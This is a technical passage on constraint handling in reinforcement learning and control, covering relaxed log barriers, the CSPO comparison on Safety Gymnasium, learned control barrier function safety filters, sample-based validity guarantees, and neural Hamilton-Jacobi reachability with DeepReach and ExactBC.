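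Smaller errors change how strongly the barrier pushes the policy away from the limit. At a true cost of 24, an estimate of 24.5 halves the apparent budget and doubles the weight μ/c, while an estimate of 23.5 reduces the weight by a third. At a true cost of 15, the same errors change the weight by about 5%. A systematic error shifts the effective limit. If the estimate is always too low by 2, a policy that settles at an estimated cost of 24.5 has a true cost of 26.5.

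### Barriers that continue past the boundary

Several methods replace the logarithm near the boundary with a function that is finite everywhere. Feller and Ebenbauer (2015), in *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems*, analyze the relaxed logarithmic barrier. With a quadratic extension, it is

- −ln c for c > δ, and
- ½[((c − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − ln δ for c ≤ δ.

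The two pieces of the relaxed barrier have the same value, slope and curvature at c = δ. As δ goes to zero, the relaxed barrier approaches the exact barrier at every feasible point. But for any fixed δ, it is finite at the boundary, so a large enough gain in the objective can outweigh the penalty.

In the earlier problem of minimizing x subject to x ≥ 0, the minimizer is x = μ if μ is at least δ, as with the true logarithm. If μ is smaller, the minimizer is x = 2δ − δ²/μ, which is infeasible once μ falls below δ/2. For δ = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, the minimizer is −0.08. Lowering μ alone therefore makes the violation worse, so the designer has to lower δ with it. Feller and Ebenbauer also propose an exponential extension, exp(1 − c/δ) − 1 − ln δ, which rises much faster outside the feasible set. With the same parameters, it gives a minimizer of about −0.013.

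The finite curvature also improves conditioning. *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019) uses a relaxed barrier partly to avoid the exact barrier's ill-conditioning. The curvature of the quadratic extension, weighted by μ, never exceeds μ/δ².

Feller and Ebenbauer can still guarantee strict constraint satisfaction for some starting states. In their controller, every term of the objective is non-negative, and the optimal total falls from one time step to the next. If the total starts below the weighted barrier's lowest value on any constraint boundary, the system can never reach a boundary. This argument requires an exact linear model and an exact solution of the optimization problem at every step, and reinforcement learning normally has neither.

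Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, designed a different function, the log-barrier extension, for training image-segmentation networks. With the weight μ included, it is

- −μ ln c for c ≥ μ², and
- −c/μ − μ ln μ² + μ for c < μ².

Past the joining point, the extension is a straight line with slope of magnitude 1/μ, so it pushes harder outside the feasible set as μ falls. In the running example with an objective of slope λ, the minimizer is still exactly μ/λ if λ is at most 1/μ. If λ is larger, the line is too shallow to stop the solver. The extension gives up continuous curvature as well as the barrier's infinite value. Kervadec and colleagues call it twice differentiable, but its second derivative drops from 1/μ³ to zero at the joining point.

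The table compares the size of the push back toward the feasible set, for μ = δ = 0.01.

| Barrier | Push at the boundary, c = 0 | Push at c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact logarithm | infinite | undefined |
| Relaxed, quadratic | 2 | 12 |
| Relaxed, exponential | 2.7 | about 60,000 |
| Log-barrier extension | 100 | 100 |

Kervadec and colleagues extend the usual guarantee to their function. With m constraints, a solution is within mμ of the best value if it is feasible and globally optimal, but the function ensures neither. They found it more stable than penalties, which are zero wherever a constraint holds. When two constraints compete, a penalty on the violated one can push the network into violating the other, and training then oscillates between them. On a synthetic task that limited both the size and the position of a region, their function reached an overlap score of 0.945 out of 1,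 compared with 0.798 for the best Lagrangian method.

Robotics researchers have put relaxed barriers into the reward. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) notes that the relaxed function still supplies a gradient when the robot violates a constraint. The method trains separate networks to predict the barrier reward and the ordinary reward, which keeps sharp penalties from destabilizing training. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) also predicts the two rewards separately, for a one-legged robot that learns to flip. It uses one relaxed barrier for a quantity's lower limit and another for its upper limit. Such barriers act on individual time steps instead of an expected total, but the policy still maximizes an average, so it can incur large penalties at a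 few steps in exchange for more reward elsewhere.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a bounded barrier. If u runs from 0 at the inner edge of a warning zone to 1 at the limit, the penalty is 1 − (1 − u)^κ and its slope is κ(1 − u)^(κ−1). For κ = 2, the slope falls from 2 at the inner edge to 0.2 at u = 0.9 and 0 at the limit, whereas the slope of the exact logarithm rises from 1 to 10 and then to infinity. The bounded penalty avoids exploding gradients, but it pushes the policy hardest at the inner edge and very little just before the limit, where a logarithmic barrier pushes hardest.

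### Proofs of safety during learning

A finite barrier lets training start from an unsafe policy, but some systems must learn on real equipment, where every policy tried should meet the limit. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) prove that a log-barrier policy gradient method meets this requirement. They keep the exact logarithm and use LB-SGD, an algorithm by Usmanova and colleagues that takes shorter steps near the boundary. Their version also accounts for the systematic error from ending runs early. If each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, stopping after 500 steps can understate the discounted cost by up to 0.66.

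Many earlier guarantees bound only the average violation over all the policies tried. With a limit of 25, policies whose costs alternate between 15 and 35 have an average violation of zero, although half of them are unsafe. Ni and Kamgarpour show that, with high probability, every policy in the sequence has an expected cost within the limit. This guarantee covers only expected cost, so single runs can still exceed the limit.

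The safety proof keeps two of LB-SGD's assumptions. The first is a known starting point that satisfies the constraints with some margin, and the second is that, near the boundary, some direction leads away from all nearby limits at once. The proof replaces the general smoothness assumption with bounds on the first and second derivatives of the log action probabilities.

If no direction leads away from all the nearby limits, policies can get exponentially close to the boundary as the barrier weight μ falls, and estimating the gradient there would take an enormous number of runs.

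Two further assumptions ensure that the final policy is close to optimal:

- The policy keeps exploring enough. A common type of policy for discrete actions, softmax, violates this condition as it becomes deterministic.
- The class of policies is rich enough to approximate the best one. Any remaining approximation error adds to the gap from the optimum.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a fixed μ, the number of runs needed for an accurate barrier gradient grows as 1/c⁴, so halving the remaining budget multiplies the number of runs by 16. Reaching a policy within ε of the optimum takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples, up to logarithmic factors, while a comparable method that guarantees only zero average violation needs ε⁻⁴. With one constraint, the number of runs per update also contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻¹⁴, which is 10²⁸ when γ = 0.99. No robot could collect that much data, so an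 engineer can use the proof to see which conditions matter but not to choose the number of runs.

In a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed safe with step sizes computed from its own samples. IPO also stayed safe, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned its step size by hand. On real equipment, such tuning could require unsafe trials.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods accept violations during training and try to correct them quickly. Many adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The multiplier reacts late, so the cost tends to oscillate around the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested IP3O on simulated balls and cars, with a cost limit of 25. Most competing algorithms had trouble finding a consistently safe policy because of oscillations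 near the boundary. IP3O had almost no violations except in the CarReach task.

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, adds a correction to the multiplier when the estimated cost exceeds the limit by an amount g. The shortest step back to the linearized boundary has length g/‖∇g‖. For g = 2, this length is 0.5 where the slope ‖∇g‖ is 4, and 4 where the slope is 0.5. CSPO therefore adds αg/‖∇g‖² to the multiplier, where α between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of the violation to remove. Unlike a barrier, this correction is zero inside the feasible set, so it does not change the solution of the original problem, but it also does not push the policy away from the boundary before a violation occurs.

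Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The five locomotion tasks penalize excessive speed, and the four navigation tasks penalize entering unsafe areas. The cost limit was 25 throughout, and each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows average returns (total rewards) near the end of training, with costs in parentheses. PPO-Lag combines PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

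| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,124 (26.6) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,270 (30.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,826 (23.8) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 186 (27.1) |
| Swimmer | 91.4 (4.8) | 64.3 (30.5) | 45.3 (25.6) |
| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 1.13 (34.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.4 (27.1) |
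| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.9 (28.6) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.4 (27.5) |

IPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on eight of the nine tasks, although an exact logarithmic barrier would have kept it below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues suggest as a reason that IPO needs to start from a feasible policy, but the experiment does not separate this effect from those of estimation errors or large steps. Tuning may also have mattered, since Liu and colleagues chose μ for each task, whereas this comparison lists a single penalty setting for IPO. CSPO used one value of α for locomotion and another for navigation.

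CSPO's average cost was below the limit on every task. Among methods that met the limit, it had the highest return on all four navigation tasks, but not on HalfCheetah, where three other methods met the limit with returns between 2,749 and 2,871. Some results varied widely between seeds, such as CSPO's return of 91.4 ± 56.3 on Swimmer.

The averages at the end of training do not show the many violations that occurred during it. Training lasted 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each, and the study measured how often costs exceeded the limit after the first 30%. On PointGoal, CSPO violated the limit in 66 epochs on average, compared with 112 for PPO-Lag. If these counts cover the remaining 350 epochs, the violation rates are 19% and 32%. On Ant, both methods had violations in about 123 epochs, or 35%. On Humanoid, CSPO had violations in 101 epochs, compared with 36 for CUP, a projection-based method.

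CSPO's advantage was clearer in recovery time. Its violations lasted 2.3 to 8.2 epochs on average, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 26.3 for PPO-Lag. Even the shortest average corresponds to more than 40,000 steps with an unsafe policy. The recovery results do not include IPO, so they cannot show whether IPO's barrier made violations rarer during training.

CSPO's correction depends on an accurate cost gradient, but Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient can be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. Because the correction divides by the squared length of the gradient, it becomes four times too strong if the estimated gradient is half its true length. To limit such errors, the program clips the resulting weight and averages it over successive updates.

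### When a soft constraint is enough

Soft constraints work with large neural networks and need no model of the environment's dynamics. They also add little computation. Kervadec and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 5% for their barrier, compared with nearly 25% for Lagrangian methods. A designer can also set a cost limit in meaningful units instead of guessing how much reward to deduct for a violation. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) used constraints to train walking controllers for several legged robots, including real ones on difficult terrain. The engineers had to tune only one reward coefficient, whereas such controllers usually require tuning many.

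A limit on the expected value is also the right requirement for some quantities. A network operator may care about average delay, and a robot's owner about total wear on its motors, so one bad run does little harm if the others make up for it.

The same averaging is the main argument against soft constraints when a single violation is serious. A robot can stay within a limit of 25 unsafe steps per run and still hit a person. The designer can lower the limit, but rare violations are hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs contain a violation takes about 300 independent runs without one.

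Reward maximization also tends to use up the cost budget. CSPO's final costs on the four navigation tasks were between 23.4 and 24.4, so a small change in the environment could push them over the budget of 25. A lower cost usually means less reward. EPO, another penalty method in the comparison, finished Ant with a cost of 13.9, but its return was 15% lower than CSPO's.

The barrier term shapes the policy's weights only during training, so nothing checks the actions the policy chooses afterward. A designer who needs such a check can add a safety filter.

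## What a learned control barrier function must satisfy at the boundary

A safety filter checks every action while the system runs, so it can enforce a limit at each moment instead of on average. Its protection depends on its control barrier function h. A learned h has to meet two conditions, and if either fails, the system can cross the limit.

### The two conditions

Most of the theory concerns systems of the form

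ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the drift (how the state moves when the input is zero), u is the input, and g(x) describes how the input acts on the state. The conditions are:

1. Containment: every state with h(x) ≥ 0 is permitted.
2. Control: at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some available input u satisfies ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h).

The left side of the second condition is ḣ, the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The function α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(h) = kh for a positive constant k. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0. The permitted rate of decrease grows with h.

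An older version of the condition required ḣ ≥ 0 at every state. As Xu and colleagues point out, this makes every level set of h a barrier. A car 50 meters from an obstacle could then never move closer. With α, only the level set h = 0 acts as a barrier.

A condition on the boundary alone would be enough for a proof but would make a poor controller. The boundary is infinitely thin, so the filter would do nothing until the state reached it, possibly at full speed, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) note in *Characterizing Safety* that the input could also jump suddenly and react strongly to noise.

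### Why the level set h = 0 decides invariance

Nagumo's theorem places a condition on ḣ only at h = 0, where any trajectory leaving the set must cross. It also requires that the gradient of h be nonzero on the boundary and that each starting state have exactly one trajectory, which a Lipschitz continuous controller ensures. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the main theorem on control barrier functions omitted the gradient assumption, although the proof relied on it.

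Konda and colleagues show why the assumption matters with h(x) = x³ and ẋ = −1. The slope of h, 3x², is zero at the boundary x = 0, so ḣ = 0 there and the condition ḣ ≥ 0 holds. The state still passes through x = 0 and leaves the set.

A different proof avoids the gradient assumption. If ḣ ≥ −kh along the whole trajectory, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt), which never becomes negative. This comparison argument works for any Lipschitz continuous α, but the inequality must also hold slightly outside the set. In the example, ḣ equals −3h^(2/3), and h^(2/3) is infinitely steep at zero, so no Lipschitz continuous α satisfies the inequality.

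Verifying a learned function requires checking the control condition where h ≥ 0 and also either ruling out a zero gradient on the boundary or extending the check to a thin layer outside it. Checking the outer layer also ensures that the controller can bring the state back after a disturbance.

### The safety filter formula

At a given state, f, g, h and ∇h are fixed, so the control condition is a single linear inequality in u. Define

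a = (∇h g)ᵀ and b = −∇h·f − α(h).

The condition is then a·u ≥ b. The filter receives a proposed action u₀ and looks for the closest action that satisfies this inequality. If a·u₀ ≥ b, it leaves u₀ unchanged. Otherwise, the closest permitted action lies on the plane a·u = b, and the shortest way to a plane is perpendicular to it, along a. Setting u = u₀ + ta and solving a·u = b gives t = (b − a·u₀)/‖a‖². Both cases fit in one formula:

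u = u₀ + [max(0, b − a·u₀)/‖a‖²] a.

The shortfall b − a·u₀ is the amount by which the proposed action misses the condition. The correction has length shortfall/‖a‖ and points in the direction in which the input raises h fastest. An error in h changes b, an error in ∇h changes both a and b, and a small ‖a‖ makes the correction large.

### A shifted level set

Suppose the system is ẋ = u, the limit is x ≤ 1, and the learned function is ĥ(x) = 1.05 − x. With α(h) = kh, the formula reduces to

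u = min(u₀, k(1.05 − x)).

If the state starts at x = 0 with k = 1 and the operator always commands u₀ = 1, the state moves at full speed until x = 0.05 and then slows. After about 3.05 seconds, it crosses the true limit at a speed of 0.05. It then approaches x = 1.05, so the filter permits a violation of 0.05. Changing k affects only how quickly the state approaches that point.

The control condition holds at every state in this example. The set x ≤ 1.05 is forward invariant under the filter, so a log of ĥ would never contain a negative value. But containment fails because ĥ is positive at forbidden states such as x = 1.03. Subtracting a margin of 0.05 from ĥ restores containment.

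An error e in ĥ moves the boundary by about e/s, where s is the slope of ĥ. If the learned function is 0.1(1 − x) + 0.05, its value at the true limit, x = 1, is again wrong by 0.05, but its boundary is at x = 1.5.

*Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) measured such a shift for a network trained to match a known barrier function. The known function was zero at 0.7854 radians and the network at about 0.7824, a difference of less than 0.2 degrees. The paper also simulated filters based on trained networks, but states that these simulations do not verify forward invariance.

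### A wrong gradient direction

Like a learned constraint, a learned h can have a small error in value and a large error in slope. Whether this is dangerous depends on where the filter gets its gradient.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, the system is again ẋ = u, and the limit is x₁ ≤ 1. The learned function ĥ = 1 − x₁ + 0.01 sin(50x₂) differs from the true function 1 − x₁ by at most 0.01. At the point (1, 0), its gradient is (−1, 0.5) instead of (−1, 0), which is 27 degrees off. If the proposed action is (1, 0), straight at the limit, the filter returns (0.2, 0.4) instead of the correct (0, 0). The state slides sideways along the wavy learned boundary and stops at x₁ = 1.01. The sideways motion is unwanted, but the filter uses the exact gradient of ĥ and so keeps ĥ ≥ 0, which means the violation never exceeds the error in value.

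This protection disappears if the value and the gradient are estimated separately. A robot might measure its distance to an obstacle accurately but misjudge the direction of the obstacle's surface, so that its value h = 1 − x₁ is exact but its gradient is rotated by 10 degrees. Suppose the proposed action has length 1 and runs parallel to the misjudged surface. At h = 0 the action satisfies the filter's condition, so the filter leaves it unchanged and the robot crosses the limit at a speed of 0.17. Beyond the limit, h is negative and the filter starts to correct the action. The robot settles at a violation of tan(10°)/k, which is 0.18 for k = 1 and 0.018 for k = 10. A larger k therefore helps against this error, although it did not help with the shifted level set.

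*Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (2022) builds both kinds of error into the condition. Suppose the value of ĥ is wrong by at most e₁ and its gradient by at most e₂. If f and g are exact, the control condition for the true h holds whenever

∇ĥ·(f + gu) + α(ĥ − e₁) ≥ e₂‖f + gu‖.

The value bound e₁ moves the boundary inward. The right side is the largest change in ḣ that a gradient error of length e₂ can cause, and it grows with the system's speed. In the robot example, e₂ is 0.17, so the filter would require a slack of at least 0.17 to allow an action of length 1.

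Larger error bounds leave fewer actions that satisfy the condition. Where ĥ = e₁ and e₂ is larger than the length of ∇ĥ, the only way to satisfy the condition is to hold the system still, which may be impossible for a system with drift, such as an aircraft.

### A gradient near zero

Multiplying h by a positive constant does not affect the filter when α(h) = kh, because the value and the gradient scale together. The filter becomes sensitive to errors when the gradient is small relative to the value. For ẋ = u and a learned function with slope −s, the filter requires u ≤ kĥ/s. If k = 1 and measurement noise or a disturbance makes ĥ equal to −0.01, the system must move away from the limit at a speed of at least 0.01 when s = 1, but at least 10 when s = 0.001. If an error of 0.002 also flips the sign of the smaller slope, the filter drives the system toward the limit at a speed of at least 10.

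Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023) point out in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* that if the safe set is closed and bounded, h must have a maximum inside it, where ∇h = 0. The zero gradient is harmless there because α(h) is positive, so every input satisfies the condition. But a learned function ĥ can also have zero gradient at points near the boundary, and if ĥ is slightly negative at such a point, no input satisfies the condition.

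Even an exact control barrier function can require very large inputs near the boundary. Alyaseen and colleagues consider a system whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must stay inside the circle x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, with the acceleration as the input. The function h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² is a valid control barrier function, and its gradient has length 2 everywhere on the boundary. But near the point (1, 0), the gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the input acts, so the input has little effect on h. On the boundary at x₂ = 0.1, the smallest safe input still has magnitude only 0.995, because the rate at which h falls without any input shrinks along with the input's effect. If the input's effect is multiplied by x₂², as in their second example, the smallest safe input has magnitude 99.5 at x₂ = 0.1 and about 10,000 at x₂ = 0.01.

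In the second system, no bounded controller can keep the state inside the circle. Alyaseen and colleagues prove that the boundary points where the filter can become discontinuous depend only on the set. Replacing h or α with another valid choice therefore does not remove these points, and the designer has to choose a different set.

Requiring the control condition to hold with some slack prevents these problems. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) notes that if the inequality is strict, the gradient of h cannot vanish on the boundary and the filter is locally Lipschitz. The slack therefore helps keep the filter's output smooth, in addition to absorbing error.

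### When no valid action exists

The filter formula puts no limit on the size of the input, so a learned function can require a larger input than real actuators can deliver.

A car is approaching a wall at distance d and speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 meters to stop, so an exact barrier function is h = d − v²/10. Suppose the learned function is ĥ = d − v²/20, as if the brakes were twice as strong. The learned safe set still lies within the constraint d ≥ 0, since ĥ is negative whenever d is. At 20 m/s, the learned boundary is at d = 20 meters, where the control condition requires braking at 10 m/s² or more, which the brakes can't do. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

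Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show that when each input has its own lower and upper limit, a valid action exists at a given state exactly when the largest possible value of a·u is at least b. To find this maximum, set each input to whichever limit contributes more to a·u. For the car at the learned boundary, a is −2 and the strongest braking is u = −5, so the maximum is 10. Since b is 20, no valid action exists there.

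The control condition protects the car only if it holds at every state in the set, because a car that meets it now may reach a state where it fails. At 20 m/s and a distance of 35 meters, ĥ is 15. With k = 1, the condition requires braking at only 2.5 m/s², so the filter finds a valid action. But the car needs 40 meters to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable.

With several actuators, the simple formula may fail to find a valid action even when one exists. Suppose a = (2, 1), b = 2.8, u₀ = (0, 0) and each input must stay between −1 and 1. The formula gives (1.12, 0.56). Cutting the first input back to 1 leaves a·u = 2.56, below the required 2.8. The correct answer is (1, 0.8). Autenrieb and colleagues find it by fixing any input that reaches its limit and dividing the remaining correction among the others. If the proposed action is within the limits, this takes at most one pass per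 input.

When a·u is almost equal to b, rounding can make the computed difference zero or more even though the exact difference is negative. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore check each result with interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed bounds on the exact value. The outcome is a verified action, a proof that no valid action exists, or a report that the case is unresolved.

If the permitted region contains states that the actuators cannot keep safe, the designer must use a smaller set. Ames and colleagues describe one method that starts from a fixed backup maneuver, such as full braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest safety distance during the maneuver. For the car, this gives exactly d − v²/10. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) instead constructs a series of sets and uses their intersection, which the limited inputs can keep invariant.

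### Why satisfying inequalities is easier than fitting a barrier

The main argument for learned certificates is that a network does not have to approximate any particular function. Vertovec and colleagues' formula for validity contains only the two conditions, with no target function or approximation error. A network can therefore satisfy it even if it differs greatly from a textbook barrier function.

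In the system ẋ = u with the limit x ≤ 1, the controller can always stop by choosing u = 0. The functions 1 − x, 0.9 − x, 5(0.95 − x) and 0.9 − x + 0.03 sin(10x) all meet both conditions. The last has its boundary near x = 0.91, so it excludes some permitted states, but the sine term does not make it unsafe.

Fitting a network to the logarithmic barrier is much harder, because that function is infinite at the boundary. A learned control barrier function can tolerate errors of a known size. Suppose 1 − x is a valid barrier function and a designer trains a network to match 0.99 − x. If the network's error is never more than 0.01, its output is at most 1 − x, so containment holds, and its boundary lies between 0.98 and 1. The control condition also still holds if the original function satisfied it with enough slack to cover the network's errors in value and gradient. Networks with smooth activation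 functions can approximate a smooth function and its gradient to any accuracy on a bounded region, so a valid network exists under these conditions.

That argument shows only that a valid network exists. Someone still has to prove that the trained network satisfies the inequalities at every point of a region. The two inequalities are also not sufficient on their own, since a network that outputs −1 everywhere satisfies both because no state has h ≥ 0, which leaves the certified set empty. Designers therefore also require h to be non-negative at certain starting states, or train the network to make the certified set as large as possible.

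The proof assumes continuous control as well as an accurate model. A digital controller holds each input for a short time T. In the system ẋ = u, a filter that always uses the largest permitted input multiplies h by 1 − kT in each period. With k = 10 and T = 0.02 seconds, h falls by 20% per period and stays positive. With k = 60 and the same T, h becomes negative after one period, even though the filter exactly satisfied the condition each time it computed an input.

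### A guarantee from samples, margins and a Lipschitz bound

If a function changes slowly enough, checking an inequality at sample points can prove that it also holds between them. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, used this idea to learn provably valid control barrier functions from recorded safe behavior. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, call this approach arguably the most popular way to obtain a guarantee without a separate verification step.

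Robey and colleagues assume that f and g are known and that an expert, such as a human driver, has supplied safe trajectories. Each recorded state xᵢ is paired with the expert's input uᵢ. The region to certify, D, is the set of points within ε of some recorded state. A thin layer N surrounds D, and the method treats all of N as unsafe, even where it is permitted.

For the control condition, define

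q(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)uᵢ) + α(h(x)),

which must be non-negative. Suppose that q(xᵢ) ≥ γ at every sample, where γ is a positive margin, and that q has a Lipschitz constant of L near the samples. Any point x in D is within ε of some sample, so

q(x) ≥ q(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ γ − Lε.

The right side is non-negative if

ε ≤ γ/L.

Under this condition, the expert's input at a sample is also valid at the unsampled points around it. The same argument proves containment. Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of h. If h ≤ −γ at samples of the layer N, and every point of N is closer than γ/L to a sample, then h is negative throughout N. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same proof.

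The function has to fall from a positive margin at safe samples to a negative one in N, and because its slope is limited, this takes some distance. With margins of 0.1 and 0.3 and a slope of at most 9, the distance is at least 0.4/9, or about 0.044. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the requirement of a positive value at safe samples closer than this to N.

Requiring a margin in the control condition also rules out some invariant sets. For the car with the exact function d − v²/10, full braking at the boundary gives ḣ = 0, which leaves no margin. A set designed for braking at 4.5 m/s² has h = d − v²/9. At 20 m/s, full braking then gives ḣ = 2.2 m/s at the boundary, but the required distance rises from 40 to 44 meters.

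The larger drawback is the number of samples required, which grows on the order of (r/ε)ⁿ for a region of diameter r with n state variables. Suppose every variable ranges from 0 to 1, the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one variable, and L = 2. A margin of 0.1 then requires ε = 0.05. A grid with one sample at the center of each cell of width 0.1 achieves this with 10ⁿ samples.

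| State variables | Samples with a margin of 0.1 | Samples with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 4,100 trillion |

With straight-line distance, a grid over six variables with a margin of 0.1 would need about 244 million samples. Expert trajectories can reduce the number of samples needed because they cover only the part of the state space that the system normally uses, but the guarantee then covers only that part.

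Robey and colleagues tested the conditions on a system with two state variables. They used a spacing of 0.0167 in the certified region and 0.033 in the surrounding layer, with a margin of 0.01 for the control condition. Where q only just meets that margin, its Lipschitz constant may be at most 0.6. The conditions held at every sample, but the check used the slopes of h and q at the samples as their Lipschitz constants. The proof requires the largest slope anywhere in the neighborhood of each sample. As an extreme example, cos(20πx) equals 1 and has zero slope at samples spaced 0.1 apart, but falls to −1 between them. The learned function was a smooth combination of 200 cosine features and may well have been valid, but it can't be proved valid from slopes at the samples alone.

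A reliable bound on the slope is harder to obtain for neural networks. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid bound for networks with common activation functions, but usually a very loose one. If the bound is ten times too large, the required spacing is ten times too small, and a problem with six variables needs a million times as many samples. The constant for q also depends on how fast the gradient of h changes. Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for bounding that rate in neural networks except sampling, which brings back the original problem.

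In their second experiment, the researchers used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to keep two simulated aircraft apart, a problem with six state variables. The training loss penalized violations of the margins but could not guarantee that the network met them. The filter prevented a collision from every starting position tested, whereas the original controller would have led to a collision from each one. However, the researchers tested this network only in simulation and did not check the conditions of their theorem.

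Strong and colleagues reduce the number of samples by adapting their spacing to the problem. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with the samples at the corners, and make h linear on each one. A solver then chooses the values at the corners subject to hard constraints. Their system moves in discrete steps from x to x⁺, and the condition at each corner, with signs adapted to h ≥ 0, is

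h(x⁺) > γᵢh(x) + BLcᵢ.

Here γᵢ ≥ 0 is a factor the solver chooses for each triangle, B is a bound on the slope of h, L is the Lipschitz constant of the system, and cᵢ is the size of the triangle. Since the error term BLcᵢ depends on the triangle, only regions where the condition is hard to satisfy need small triangles. At the boundary, h(x) is zero, so the next state must be inside the set by more than the error term. With B = 1, L = 1 and a triangle of size 0.05, h must rise above 0.05 in one step. The method therefore cannot certify a set in which a boundary state moves to another boundary state. Standard triangulation methods also become difficult beyond about six dimensions, and Strong and colleagues tested their method on two-dimensional systems.

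## Learned reachability functions and errors that mark unsafe states as safe

Computing a barrier function from a backup maneuver requires a good maneuver, and often nobody knows one, for example when three aircraft must all avoid one another. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the best maneuver and the set of safe states together by solving a differential equation. Exact solvers can handle only small systems, so researchers train neural networks to satisfy the equation approximately. The most dangerous errors these networks make are falsely safe states, which are unsafe states marked as safe.

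### The value function and its sign

Let c(x) be a known constraint function, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value function is the largest minimum clearance that any control can achieve:

V(x, t) = max over controls of the lowest c(x) from time t to time T.

V is positive if some control avoids every obstacle until the end of the horizon, T, and zero or negative otherwise. When there are disturbances, V is defined for the worst case.

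For the earlier car, with distance d, speed v and brakes of 5 m/s², V equals the exact barrier function d − v²/10 if the horizon is long enough for the car to stop. At 20 m/s and 35 meters, V is −5, so a network that overestimates V by 6 meters marks this unsafe state as safe. The same error at 100 meters doesn't change the classification, because the true value there is 60. An error can change a state's classification only if it is at least as large as the magnitude of V, so small errors can do this only near V = 0.

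The value also depends on the horizon T. With a one-second horizon, the value at 35 meters is 17.5, because the car would not hit the wall until 2.6 seconds had passed. A positive value therefore does not guarantee safety after T.

The value function satisfies

min{∂V/∂t + H, c(x) − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = c(x).

H is the fastest rate at which the control can raise V by moving the state. The second term keeps V from exceeding c, because the lowest future clearance cannot exceed the current one. Where V is below c, the closest approach is still to come, so V stays constant along the best trajectory and the first term is zero.

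The requirement V(x, T) = c(x) is the equation's boundary condition. It applies at time T, rather than at the constraint boundary, and the solver gets the obstacle locations from it. Traditional solvers compute V on a grid of states, which limits them to about five state variables.

### DeepReach and its soft boundary condition

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a neural network V̂ that takes a state and a time as inputs. They train it on random points with a loss that has two parts:

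- the residual, |min{∂V̂/∂t + H, c − V̂}|, which measures how badly V̂ violates the equation
- the boundary error, |V̂(x, T) − c(x)|, at points where t = T

A weight λ sets the balance between them. The residual alone would not be enough, because a constant function that never exceeds c has zero derivatives and so satisfies the equation exactly, but contains no information about safety.

The network's gradient must also be accurate, because it appears in the equation and determines the control. ReLU networks have piecewise constant gradients, so Bansal and Tomlin use sine activations. They start training at t = T and gradually extend it to earlier times, since each value depends on the values just after it. They demonstrated the method on problems with nine and ten state variables.

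The boundary condition is a soft constraint in this method. The designer knows c exactly, but training can still leave an error in it if that makes the residual smaller elsewhere.

### ExactBC

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, build the condition into the function. Their method, ExactBC, defines

V̂(x, t) = c(x) + (T − t)·N(x, t),

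where N is the network's output. At t = T the second term is zero, so the boundary condition holds whatever the network's weights are. Training uses only the residual, and there is no λ to choose. An error e in N changes V̂ by (T − t)e, which shrinks to zero as t approaches T.

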